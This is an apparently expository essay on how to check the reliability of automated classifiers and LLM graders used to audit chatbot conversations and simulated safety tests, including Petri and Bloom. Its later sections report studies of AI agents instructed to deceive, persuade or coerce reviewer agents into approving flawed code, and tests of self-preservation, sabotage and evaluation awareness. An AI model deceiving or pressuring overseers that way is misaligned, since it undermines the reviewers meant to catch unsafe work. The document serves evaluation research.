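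The arithmetic is right if the error rates are equal. Suppose 60% of messages in one group and 40% in the other are collaborative, and the classifier correctly labels 70% of both collaborative and non-collaborative messages. The measured shares will be 54% and 46%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 8.

But hiding the group from the classifier does not guarantee equal error rates across groups, because their messages can differ. In this experiment, people who thought they had a weaker model also wrote longer messages on the acronym task. If the classifier tends to wrongly label longer messages as collaborative, it will mislabel more of this group's messages and could create a gap where none exists. To rule this out, annotators would need to label enough messages from each group to compare the classifier's error rates, preferably comparing messages of similar length.

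### What people use ChatGPT for

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the best-known study of chatbot use. It classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with an automated, privacy-preserving pipeline, and had to get its human labels from a different set of conversations. It found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use. It also introduced a classifier that sorts messages into requests for information or advice, requests for the chatbot to do something, and "expressing," which covers messages that are neither.

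According to a critical post on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and the annotators often disagreed with one another. A random sample of 149 is about equally precise for ten thousand conversations or ten million, so it doesn't matter much that, as the post objects, 149 is tiny next to millions of messages. If a classifier got 80% of the 149 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 73% to 86%. The bigger problem is again that the sample came from WildChat.

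*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a four-country study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella that shares the paper's title, could test its classifiers on the conversations it studied because 1,252 people had donated their full ChatGPT histories. One author labeled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the author and the model, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for whether a conversation was about work, coursework or personal matters, but only 0.55 for whether the user was asking, doing or expressing.

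The problem category was expressing, which the model assigned too often. It found 78% of the conversations the author put in this category, but only 35% of those it labeled as expressing belonged there. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat their figure for expressing, roughly a fifth of conversations in each country, as an upper bound. The formula from the previous section gives a more likely value of about 9% (20% × 0.35 / 0.78).

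A change in the definition of "expressing" may explain many of these errors. In the OpenAI study, a message counts as expressing only if it asks for nothing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella redefined the category as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. Under the new definition, a conversation fits two categories if, for example, the user describes their symptoms and then asks what a new medicine does. One of the two researchers read 400 conversations labeled as expressing and found that nearly all contained a request. Letting a conversation have both labels would probably improve agreement more than switching to a better model.

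The paper's claim that expressing has grown needs a separate check. Among people with long histories, the share of expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first and last active months. This would be good evidence of growth if the classifier made the same kinds of errors throughout the three years, but 194 coded conversations are too few to show whether it did. Coding another few hundred, half from each end of the period, would help.

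### What low agreement between people can mean

Moderate agreement between annotators is normal in this kind of work. In *Working with AI* (2025), three annotators matched 100 chatbot conversations to lists of work activities, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. Moderate agreement can have several causes, and each requires a different response.

If the coders were careless, their disagreements will be scattered, and each coder will often code the same text differently the second time. The simplest test is to give each coder some of the same texts again a few weeks later. Researchers can also plant a few obvious cases, as survey companies do. If careful coders do much better, the solution is more training or fewer texts per day.

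The codebook may be vague. If so, the disagreements tend to share a describable feature, such as the absence of a task in the "Hi" conversations. Coders can usually fix this by adding a rule, but they may end up agreeing only about the examples they have discussed.

*The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) shows how large that effect can be. Two annotators labeled what students were trying to do in messages to ChatGPT, and refined their instructions until their kappa for broad categories reached 0.91. When two more people used the finished instructions on the same messages, average agreement among all four was 0.74. On new messages that nobody had discussed, it fell to 0.58. For a large audit, 0.58 is the most relevant figure, because almost every message is new. The model's agreement with people on the new messages was also 0.58, so it did as well as the human coders, though well below 0.91.

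Coders may also disagree about the concept itself. Suppose a user says that a dead parent sent them a sign, and the chatbot replies, "What a beautiful message from her." A religious coder may see ordinary kindness, and another coder may see sycophancy. Each would probably repeat their own label a month later and keep it after discussing the case. A stricter rule could make them agree, but only by adopting one coder's view. Researchers who suspect this kind of disagreement should check whether the labels differ by the coders' background and report the results separately for each view.

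Finally, a low kappa may only mean that the sample contains too few positive cases. For the code about chatbots dismissing counterevidence, Moore and colleagues' raters agreed unanimously on 16 of 20 messages. Yet kappa was slightly negative (−0.07), because only four of the 60 individual labels were "yes" and each was for a different message. To learn whether the raters understand the code in the same way, the researchers would need to find more messages that might qualify.

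Readers can rarely tell from the published kappa which of these causes applies. Researchers can find out by reading the disagreements. Moore and colleagues did this for their weakest codes and published an example for each, with a comment on what went wrong. In one, a chatbot asks the user to put down a knife. The model labeled this as discouraging violence against others, but the message seems to be about self-harm, so the codebook was clear and the label was wrong.

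### When people are not a gold standard

When three raters can't agree on a label, it may seem unfair to count the model as wrong for disagreeing with two of them, because the model is sometimes right. Moore and colleagues describe a message in which a chatbot claims to feel the user's feet on the ground. Two of the three raters didn't count this as the chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, but when the researchers reread the message, they thought those raters probably should have.

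One response to disagreement is adjudication, in which the coders discuss each case or a more experienced person decides. This corrects slips and helps find gaps in the codebook, but it can also hide real disagreement, particularly if one coder is senior to the others. Adjudicators should not know which label came from the model, or the process turns into label review. Studies should also publish the agreement from before adjudication, since agreement afterwards is 100% by design.

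An audit could also keep all the labels instead of reducing them to a majority. In the random half of Moore and colleagues' sample, all three raters flagged 13 of the 280 messages (5%), at least two flagged 25 (9%), and at least one flagged 47 (17%). Reporting that range would also help readers interpret the model's total of 49 flagged messages, which is close to the 47 that at least one rater flagged. The published totals do not show whether they were the same messages.

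*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) makes a more optimistic argument. Two reviewers classified conversations by domain without seeing the model's labels. Kappa was 0.605 among the two reviewers and the model, and 0.743 between the model and the reviewers' consensus. The paper takes the higher number as a sign that the remaining disagreements reflect real ambiguity rather than systematic error. That may be so, but the reviewers could have a consensus only on conversations where they initially agreed or resolved their differences through discussion. If the researchers left out the conversations on which the reviewers disagreed, they removed the hardest ones, and the model's score would rise whatever the cause of its errors. It is more reassuring that the score was nearly the same on conversations the researchers had not used to develop the classifier.

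Morabito and colleagues treat agreement between people as a "practical ceiling" for an automated scorer. This is too generous to the scorer, because agreement between people is usually measured between individuals, while the scorer is compared with a majority judgment, which is more accurate than an individual's.

Suppose three coders each label 80% of replies correctly, make their mistakes independently, and see equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Two of them will agree on 68% of replies, for a kappa of 0.36. Their majority label will be right 90% of the time, and an equally accurate fourth coder will have a kappa of 0.48 against it. A model with a kappa of 0.36 against the majority is right only 73% of the time, so it is less accurate than the coders even though its kappa equals theirs with one another. A perfect model would have a kappa of 0.79, so a model can also agree with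 the majority more than the coders agree with one another. In another part of Morabito and colleagues' study, a model's image scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.575, while the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.387.

### The alternative annotator test

A fairer comparison gives the person and the model the same job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* to test whether a model could replace one member of a group of at least three coders. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each label 100 chatbot replies as sycophantic or not, and a model labels the same replies.

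1. Set Anna's labels aside. For each reply, work out what share of the remaining coders (Ben and Carla) gave the same label as Anna, and what share gave the same label as the model. Whoever has the higher share wins that reply, and a tie counts for both.
2. Add up the results. Suppose the model wins 8 replies, Anna wins 10, and they tie on 82. The model did at least as well as Anna on 90% of replies, and she did at least as well as the model on 92%.
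3. Subtract an allowance, written ε, from Anna's score, because a model is cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the coders are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. Then use a statistical test, usually a paired t-test, to check that the model's score is above the reduced one. With an allowance of 0.15, the model needs to beat 77%, and its 90% does so clearly (p ≈ 0.002).
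4. Repeat the comparison with Ben set aside, then Carla, and correct the p-values for having run several tests.
5. Count how many of the coders the model beat. If it beat at least half of them, it passes. Here that means two of the three.

Without an allowance, the model in this example would fail against Anna, since it scored slightly lower than she did. Experts get the largest allowance because their time costs the most. An auditor who cares more about accuracy than cost should choose a smaller one before seeing the results.

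With three coders and yes-or-no labels, a reply on which Ben and Carla disagree is a tie, because any label matches exactly one of them. The most contested replies therefore don't affect who wins. This is reasonable if nobody knows the right answer, but it means that passing the test is no evidence that the model handles those replies well.

The test can also be too easy to pass when the behavior is rare. Suppose each coder flags 2% of 1,000 replies, and the model flags none. The model can score below Anna only on replies that all three coders flagged, and there are at most 20 of those. It therefore trails her by at most two percentage points, well within even the smallest allowance, and passes without finding any cases. For rare behavior, auditors should run the test on a sample with many likely cases and also report precision and recall.

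Hicke and Tomlinson had two coders, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had one, so neither team could run this test. Moore and colleagues had three raters for every message, as did Morabito and colleagues, so both teams could run it on their existing labels.

A model that passes agrees with the group of coders about as well as one of its members does, but the whole group may be wrong. Moore and colleagues' raters had to judge whether a user believed something impossible or was only playing along with a story. A model that matched their judgments perfectly would repeat all their misreadings. The users are better placed to know what they believed. Many of them also took part in an interview study, and the researchers report that these users' accounts supported what was in the logs. Showing users some of their messages and asking what they believed at the time would check both the coders and the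 model, though people may not remember accurately and some may find the messages painful to reread.

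## Eight models, 48 codebooks: how far the categories depend on the model

Moore and colleagues wrote their own codebook and used a model only to apply it. In many audits, a model also creates the categories, so another model might have produced different categories and percentages. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) tested this in *Who Writes the Codebook?* by giving eight models the same texts.

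The texts came from 668 workplace interviews at one organization, covering six themes such as AI training and employee engagement. An AI system conducted the interviews, but the eight models saw only people's answers. The researchers split the answers into 13,166 units, nearly all 80 words or shorter.

### Each model's own codebook and a shared one

For each theme, every model read the same 15 interviews and wrote a codebook of at most 30 codes. Each code had a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and an example. Eight models and six themes gave 48 codebooks. Each model then coded all the texts three times with its own codebook and three times with the one Claude Opus 4.8 wrote. These two codebooks are the same for Opus, so there were 15 pairings of model and codebook per theme, for a total of 6 × 15 × 3 = 270 coding runs.

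An audit normally uses one model throughout, and having a model code with its own codebook shows how consistent that whole procedure is. This can't show whether two models read a text the same way, because their codebooks contain different codes. If one model labels a remark "workload intensity" and another labels it "working hours", they may have understood it identically. If two models share a codebook and choose different codes, they must be applying the same definitions differently.

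| Model | Codes per codebook | Units given a code | Alpha, own codebook | Alpha, shared codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
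| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The alphas in the table measure agreement among three runs of the same model. When Tamme and colleagues compared different models on the shared codebook, alpha fell to between 0.66 and 0.72, depending on the theme, and averaged about 0.69.

An alpha of 0.69 means that the models disagreed 31% as much as they would by chance. Repeated runs of a single model on the shared codebook averaged 0.84, or 16% of chance disagreement. So an auditor would get roughly half of the disagreement between models just by running one model twice. The other half comes from models applying the same definitions differently, which an auditor who only reruns one model would miss.

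A unit can have several codes, and the measure is strict about partial overlap. If one model assigns "working hours" and "stress" and another assigns only "stress", that counts as two-thirds of a complete disagreement. But two models that both leave a unit uncoded count as agreeing, and with their own codebooks the models left between a quarter and two-fifths of the units uncoded, in some cases because a model skipped the unit in its output. These alphas are therefore hard to compare with those from studies where each text gets exactly one label.

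Models were no more consistent using codebooks they had written themselves than using the shared one. Alpha was slightly higher on the shared codebook for five of the seven models other than Opus.

### How the codebook changes the findings

The codebooks differed a good deal. On workload, Opus wrote separate codes for overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 wrote three codes, one for intensity and sustainability, one for prioritizing and allocating tasks, and one for fragmentation and task switching.

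How finely a codebook divides a topic can change which problem looks most common, even when every remark is coded correctly. Suppose 100 remarks are about workload and 40 are about poor communication. If one codebook puts 60 of the workload remarks under a single broad code, workload ranks first. If another spreads all 100 evenly over five codes, each has 20 and communication ranks first. An audit that reports the most common kind of failure should therefore check whether the ranking changes when it merges related codes.

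The models also differed in which codes they gave levels, such as low, medium and high satisfaction. For employee engagement, Haiku gave levels to 15 of its 16 codes and DeepSeek to none of its 27. A researcher who accepted Haiku's codebook might report how satisfied people were, while one who accepted DeepSeek's could report only how many mentioned a subject.

Nobody analyzed the interviews by hand, so the study can't show which codebook was best or which labels were right. For example, DeepSeek wrote more codes than Opus but applied them to fewer units, and we can't tell whether DeepSeek missed relevant remarks or Opus coded irrelevant ones.

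Each model also wrote only one codebook per theme. The gap between 15 and 25 codes is probably real because it is averaged over six themes, but the split of the workload codes could be an accident of one run. Having each model write five codebooks per theme would show how much of the variation comes from the model. The alphas don't reliably show which model is most consistent, because the models ran with different settings. In a small side test, Gemini's alpha rose from 0.76 to 0.82 when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned.

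The texts were also people's answers, not AI outputs. Models may agree less about whether a chatbot flattered someone than about whether an employee mentioned working hours. An AI audit would need to repeat the comparison on its own conversations. Tamme and colleagues wrote up their method as an eight-step procedure partly so that others could do this.

### What survives a change of settings

Researchers who use topic models have a similar problem, because the topics can change with the random start, the number of topics and the way they prepare the text. *TopicCheck*, by Chuang, Roberts and colleagues, presents a tool that compares many runs by matching each topic with at most one topic from every other run. If no topic in a run is similar enough, the tool leaves a gap in its chart, so the gaps show which topics are unstable.

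They tried it on 50 runs of one model, with identical settings, on 13,250 texts from political blogs. Topics about Barack Obama and John McCain appeared in all 50 runs, and a topic about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan appeared in 49. Topics about the economy were less stable. Half of the runs found a broad topic about it, and the rest found one or two narrower ones, about taxes and the financial crisis. No run found all three of these topics. Topics about global warming and women's rights appeared in some runs but not others.

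Someone who ran the model once might report how much bloggers wrote about taxes, while someone else might find no such topic. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) had already shown that different runs can even support contradictory conclusions. A researcher who saw all 50 runs could safely report on the wars, and would probably define one economy category by hand before counting it.

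Preparing the text differently can remove a topic. Chuang and colleagues took 2,398 news reports on the rise of China and removed rare words at ten levels of severity, with six runs at each level. A topic about the Beijing Olympics appeared only at the two mildest levels. Another topic shifted from Hong Kong alongside Taiwan and Macau to Hong Kong's own system of government. *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning* (2018) also finds that such choices have profound effects on results, and provides software for testing how sensitive a result is to them.

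Researchers can use stability to choose the number of topics. *How Many Topics?* (2014) describes methods that fit a model to different subsamples at each candidate number and measure how well the results agree. Models with more topics can be more stable. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) found that changing the random seed, the number that determines the random start, mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200. That result concerns the model's overall structure, so a single narrow topic could still appear with some seeds and not others.

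How strictly topics should match between runs depends on the purpose. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) compared its topics with those from five other seeds but allowed one topic to match several, so a topic split in two would not count as missing. By that standard, some of the blog runs without a broad economy topic might still count as having found it. Newer methods that cluster embeddings need the same checks. *TriTopic* (2026) reports an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs of standard software, close to the 0.74 found for the climate comments.

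A stable category can still be wrong. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 artificial collections of documents from the same ten known topics and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. The main exception was a set of topics with no words in common, for which LDA recovered each topic's top ten words almost perfectly. Topics in real conversations overlap, so auditors can't count on that exception.

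In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat stability as a precondition for validity. They advise researchers to vary the embedding model, the wording of prompts and the way they combine embeddings, and to report how much the scores change. In their example, eight versions of a score for gratitude agreed well on 2,000 texts (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the texts' topics, estimated from their words, explained 78% of the variation in one such score. That may be harmless for gratitude, which people usually express with words such as "thanks", but for sycophancy it would suggest that the score depends heavily on what a conversation is about.

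Li and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on social measurement. Stability or reliability was the best-documented quantitative check, and 11 papers tested it rigorously. None of the 17 fully demonstrated that its measure was distinct from things like topic and style.

An audit that clusters conversations should therefore vary the number of clusters and the summarizing model as well as the random start. Three starts, two numbers of clusters and three summarizing models would make 18 runs, and the audit could report how many runs produced each category. Categories that appear with only one summarizing model are the most suspect, although a stronger model may also detect something the others miss. Reading some of the conversations would settle whether such a category is real.

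### Finding categories in one half and testing them in the other

Even a stable category can mislead if researchers chose it because it showed a difference. Suppose two versions of a chatbot are equally warm, and an auditor reads ten replies from each, looking for signs of warmth. The table shows how many replies contain each sign, first in this sample and then in ten new replies from each version.

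| Sign in the reply | Old version, first 10 | New version, first 10 | Old version, next 10 | New version, next 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sympathy | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Exclamation mark | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| User's name | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Compliment or sympathy | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

After seeing the first 20 replies, the auditor defines a warm reply as one with a compliment or sympathy. By that definition, the new version is three times as warm. If the auditor had fixed the definition in advance, a gap this extreme would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But four signs of warmth allow 15 definitions of the form "any of these", and the auditor picked one that fitted the data. The definition is sensible, so no reader of the report would object to it. The difference disappears in the next 20 replies.

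*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict rule for the kind of random split that Grimmer and King recommend. Researchers may revise the categories as often as they like on the first part, but may use the second part only once, to test their claims. They should set the second part aside before doing anything else, including preparing the text.

Fixing the categories on separate texts also keeps them from depending on who got the treatment. In one of their examples, two people would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes otherwise. Two others would write about polarization if treated and about immigration otherwise. If the experimenter treats only the first two, the responses cover only morals and immigration. If the experimenter treats one person from each pair, all four subjects appear. If the categories come from these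 responses, two runs of the same experiment may not measure the same things.

Egami and colleagues found that following the rule can require a new experiment. They were studying how an immigrant's criminal record affects the punishment people think he deserves for entering the country illegally, and they used a topic model to sort people's written reasons. When they opened the test half in their second experiment, they realized that some topic labels were inaccurate. Relabeling the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran a third experiment with 1,094 new participants. Two team members labeled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before looking at the test half. The third experiment confirmed that people who read about an earlier violent crime wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment.

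Splitting also leaves less data for each step. An even split is a reasonable default, but large collections need a smaller share for discovery. For a study of more than 100,000 consumer complaints about banks, Egami and colleagues used 10% to find categories and 90% to test them. An audit of a million conversations would have more than enough data to do the same. Auditors should keep all of a user's conversations in the same part, since a person who writes to the chatbot the same way every day could otherwise create the same pattern in both.

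Anthropic's work on values partly follows the rule. The researchers built their fixed list of values from one set of conversations and counted the values in a later set. But they derived the four axes from the same conversations in which they compared the models. With more than 300,000 conversations, chance probably doesn't explain the differences, though the researchers could easily have held half the conversations back. Moore and colleagues read samples from all 19 people's logs before they settled on their codes, and then counted the codes in the same logs. To follow the rule, they would have had to set aside several people's logs entirely, and with so few participants they would have lost a lot of their data.

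Auditors could automate the procedure to look for differences between two chatbots. A model would read half of the replies and propose, say, 50 differences, each written as a yes-or-no question about a single reply. A grader would then answer the questions for the other half without seeing which chatbot wrote each reply. If the chatbots were identical, two or three of the 50 differences would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so auditors should use a stricter one, such as 0.1%.

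A split protects only against patterns that arise by chance. If the grader mislabels long replies as warm, and the new version writes longer replies, both halves will show the same false difference.

### Agreement between models from different companies

A second model from another company might catch such errors. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) proposes using models from different companies to validate each other where expert labels are too expensive. Chen describes this as an intermediate check that does not remove the need for human coding.

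The study covers 85 interviews with four public commentators, including the investor Ray Dalio. Counting words such as "absolutely" and "never" suggested that all four sounded more certain in months when they were more negative. The correlation for Dalio was 0.85. When the language model Doubao labeled all 32,625 sentences instead, his correlation fell to 0.21. Individual sentences support the lower figure. For example, Dalio said he could be "never absolutely totally confident", which the word count had scored as certainty.

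To check Doubao's labels, Chen had GPT-5.4 also label ten samples of 100 sentences. The average correlation between negative and hedged sentences was 0.007 in Doubao's labels and 0.013 in GPT-5.4's. For negative and emphatic sentences, it was 0.183 and 0.124. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Chen concludes that the findings do not depend on the model.

This is weak evidence, because the test compares correlations rather than labels. Suppose a sample has 20 negative sentences and 80 others. One model marks 2 of the negative sentences and 8 of the others as hedged, and the other marks the same numbers but ten different sentences. The correlation between negativity and hedging is exactly zero for both models, although they never agree that a sentence is hedged. Publishing kappa for the 1,000 sentences that both models labeled would have been more informative.

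The check also provides little evidence about one of the study's main findings, that some speakers hedge more in months when they are more negative. For the economist Kenneth Rogoff, the monthly correlation was 0.88, yet with both models there was almost no relation between negativity and hedging within single sentences. Both results can be true, because a month may contain more negative sentences and more hedged sentences without the same sentences being both. The GPT-5.4 results therefore do not confirm the monthly pattern.

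Another part of the same study provides the best argument against relying on agreement. Chen repeated the word counts with two well-known word lists that other researchers had compiled. All three lists gave a significant positive correlation between negativity and certainty for all four speakers. By Chen's account, all three were wrong because counting words ignores how a sentence uses them. Language models don't have that weakness, but models trained on much of the same text may well share others.

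The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose two models each label 90% of replies correctly as sycophantic or not.

| Overlap between the models' errors | Replies they agree on | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 82% | 98.8% |
| Half of each model's errors shared | 90% | 94.4% |
| All errors shared | 100% | 90% |

As the models' errors overlap more, the models agree more often, but the labels they agree on become less accurate. High agreement could therefore mean that both models are very accurate or that they make the same mistakes, and distinguishing the two requires an independent source of labels.

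A model from another company does not necessarily judge independently. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama resembled GPT-4. Tamme and colleagues, using a codebook written by an Anthropic model, found that four Anthropic models agreed with one another only slightly more (alpha about 0.71) than four models from four other companies did (0.68). They caution that their results do not show that models from different companies judge independently.

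Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement for finding problems. If two models give a reply opposite labels, at least one has made a mistake or the codebook is unclear. An auditor could have people blind-code 100 replies on which the models disagree and 200 on which they agree, both chosen at random. If the coders choose a different label for 20 of the 200, and a closer reading confirms that the coders are right, the models are wrong about 10% of the time even when they agree. A third model that had learned the same mistakes would not reveal these errors.

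## Automated graders in simulated tests of AI behavior

Most of the audits described so far began with conversations that people had with a chatbot. In a simulated test, a model called the auditor stages a situation and plays the user. The model under test, the target, responds, and a third model, the grader, scores the transcript. Because the transcripts contain no real users, anyone can read and code them. But the scenarios are not a sample of real use, so it is hard to say what a percentage from such a test means.

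### How Petri and Bloom work

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from short descriptions of situations to test, called seed instructions. One built-in seed is about sycophancy toward a user in a manic episode. From that description, an auditor model invents the user, writes the target model's standing instructions, sends it messages, and makes up the results of any software tools the target tries to use. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach.

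A conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default. The grader then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions and cites specific messages to justify each score, according to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version. The dimensions include sycophancy, awareness of being tested, and "concerning" behavior in general. Anthropic's first release also covered deception, encouragement of delusions, self-preservation, power-seeking and reward hacking (meeting the literal terms of a task but not its intent).

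Petri is mainly a tool for discovery. For measurement, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a companion tool that tests one behavior at a time. A researcher describes the behavior and can add example transcripts. A model works out what the description covers, invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out, and acts out each one with the target. A grader then scores every transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The main result is the elicitation rate:

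elicitation rate = transcripts scoring 7 or more / all transcripts

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues published rates of four behaviors in 16 models: sycophancy toward delusions, sabotage when instructed, self-preservation, and a model's bias toward itself when it acts as a judge. Each rate comes from three sets of 100 transcripts.

### How often the graders agree with people

To check Bloom's grader, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors, and had 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.72 to 0.93. The 0.86 is also the highest of 11 noisy results, and the highest tends to be an overestimate. The researchers also chose transcripts from across the range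 of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, as it did for Clio's concern scores.

The elicitation rate also depends on how high the scores are, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. If people would give 20 of 100 transcripts a 7 or more and another 15 a 6, a grader that scored everything one point higher would report a rate of 35% instead of 20%. The researchers partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, with "high" starting at 7. Opus and people agreed most consistently at the two ends. Comparing scores by group is the right check, but if the 40 transcripts were spread evenly across the three groups, only about 13 were in the high group.

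Another of their tests needed no human labels. They instructed a Claude model to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and checked whether Bloom reported a higher rate of that quirk than for the same model without the instruction. It did for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence of hypothesis validity, since the researchers knew in advance which model should score higher. However, they used the same description of each quirk to instruct the model and to tell Bloom what to look for. The test therefore shows that Bloom can detect behavior that fits its description, but Bloom could have passed even with a poor description of flattery.

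There is less evidence about Petri's graders. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an audit in which two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded each of the resulting 362 transcripts per target. The release gives no comparison with human raters. It counts 1,086 scores per target, but these are not independent, because each seed contributes six.

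Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, compared Petri's grader with their own labels for 65 transcripts. The transcripts had already been flagged for evaluation awareness, meaning the target seemed to realize it was being tested. A grader that scored one dimension at a time matched their labels better than Petri's standard grader, which scores all dimensions at once. They kept the standard grader for "concerning" behavior because that score sums up the others. Since all 65 transcripts had been flagged, the comparison doesn't show how often graders fail to detect awareness.

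Their data also show how an average can hide a disagreement between graders. If one grader gives a 3 and another gives a 7, the average is 5, which matches neither grader. One dimension records whether the target puts a user's wishes above its standing instructions. On about 150 transcripts, Claude Opus 5 never scored this dimension above 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 scores of 5 or higher, typically to transcripts in which Opus 5 rated the target's behavior as admirable.

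These scores matter because developers publish them in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the tool independent of any AI company. *Petri*, an outside summary of the tool, describes the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which three graders, again from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored each transcript and the published figures were averages of all three. Averaging reduces the effect of errors made by only one grader, but not of errors that all three share. To interpret a system card's deception score, a reader would need to know how often people agree with the graders about deception in similar transcripts.

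### A grader checked by 247 people

Smith, Guo and colleagues ran a much larger check in *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026), which tests whether one AI agent can sway another. In three of its five settings, an agent asks for approval of a flawed proposal, such as code with a security weakness, and a second agent reviews it against a written policy. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. Compared with runs that had no such instruction, approvals rose by 31 percentage points with deception, 19 with persuasion and 6 with coercion.

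Claude Sonnet 5 graded each transcript on up to four yes-or-no questions: whether the first agent argued for its proposal, made a threat, refused to take part, or changed the proposal. It also listed specific findings, such as a quoted sentence labeled "false claim".

The researchers then recruited 247 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The annotators rated 300 transcripts, 53 of them twice, for 353 ratings. In Part 1, they read a conversation and answered the same yes-or-no questions without seeing the grader's answers. In Part 2, they saw each of the grader's findings and said whether it was correct.

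| | Annotator agrees with grader | Kappa | Two annotators agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1, all questions** | 75% | 0.45 | 68% | 0.27 |
| Argued for the proposal | 75% | 0.47 | 58% | 0.17 |
| Made a threat | 82% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.39 |
| Refused to take part | 70% | 0.24 | 66% | 0.08 |
| Changed the proposal | 73% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.09 |
| **Part 2, all findings** | 81% | – | 76% | 0.14 |
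| Persuasion | 76% | – | 75% | 0.19 |
| Coercion | 83% | – | 77% | 0.29 |
| False claims | 85% | – | 77% | 0.01 |
| Falsehoods the agent admitted | 89% | – | 81% | −0.04 |

The grader looks mediocre in Part 1, with a kappa of 0.45, and good in Part 2, with acceptance rates of 76% to 89%, partly because the two parts use different statistics. Raw agreement in Part 1 was 75%, only six points below the 81% in Part 2. The grader and the annotators each answered "yes" about a third of the time, so they would have agreed on about 55% of answers by chance, and kappa corrects for that. Nobody can calculate the same kappa for Part 2, because every item there is something the grader asserted, so the grader's answer never varies.

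The tasks also differ. Part 1 is blind coding, in which annotators had to search a long conversation and decide for themselves what counted as a threat, so their answers could reveal both wrong flags and missed threats. Part 2 is label review, with the quotation and label already supplied. It measures only precision, so the result would be the same even if the grader had missed half of the false claims.

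Annotators in Part 2 agreed only slightly more often than chance, which is another reason for caution. They agreed on 76% of findings, while two people who each accepted 83% at random would agree on about 72%. For false claims, kappa was 0.01, so when one annotator rejected a finding, the other was hardly more likely than usual to reject it. The overall acceptance rate of 85% could still be about right, even though the annotators did not agree on which findings to reject. In a separate audit of 104 transcripts, 23% of the false-claim flags were wrong. The researchers then removed five common kinds of mistake, which made up about 6% of all false-claim findings. If the audited transcripts were typical, about 18% of the remaining flags would be wrong, close to the 15% that annotators rejected.

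The grader is probably better than its kappa in Part 1 suggests, because the annotators made mistakes too. They were not specialists, and they were instructed not to worry about the technical details of privacy law or code. They agreed with each other 68% of the time, as expected if each was right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently. In that case, the grader must be right about 92% of the time to agree with them on 75% of answers. When two annotators agreed, the grader should then have matched them 87% of the time, and it matched them 84% of the time.

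On some questions, though, the annotators disagreed with the grader systematically. Smith and colleagues read 48 disagreements, giving priority to those where both annotators had rejected the grader's label. Twelve were clear errors under the grader's own rules. For example, it recorded a refusal to take part when the agent had only declined to revise a report. Almost all of the other 36 came from ambiguous rules. The grader counted any offer to change the proposal, while annotators stopped counting once the reviewer had rejected it. For three types of persuasion, the grader followed the broad examples in its prompt, while annotators followed the narrower definitions. Rewriting the codebook might resolve these cases in a way that hiring more annotators would not.

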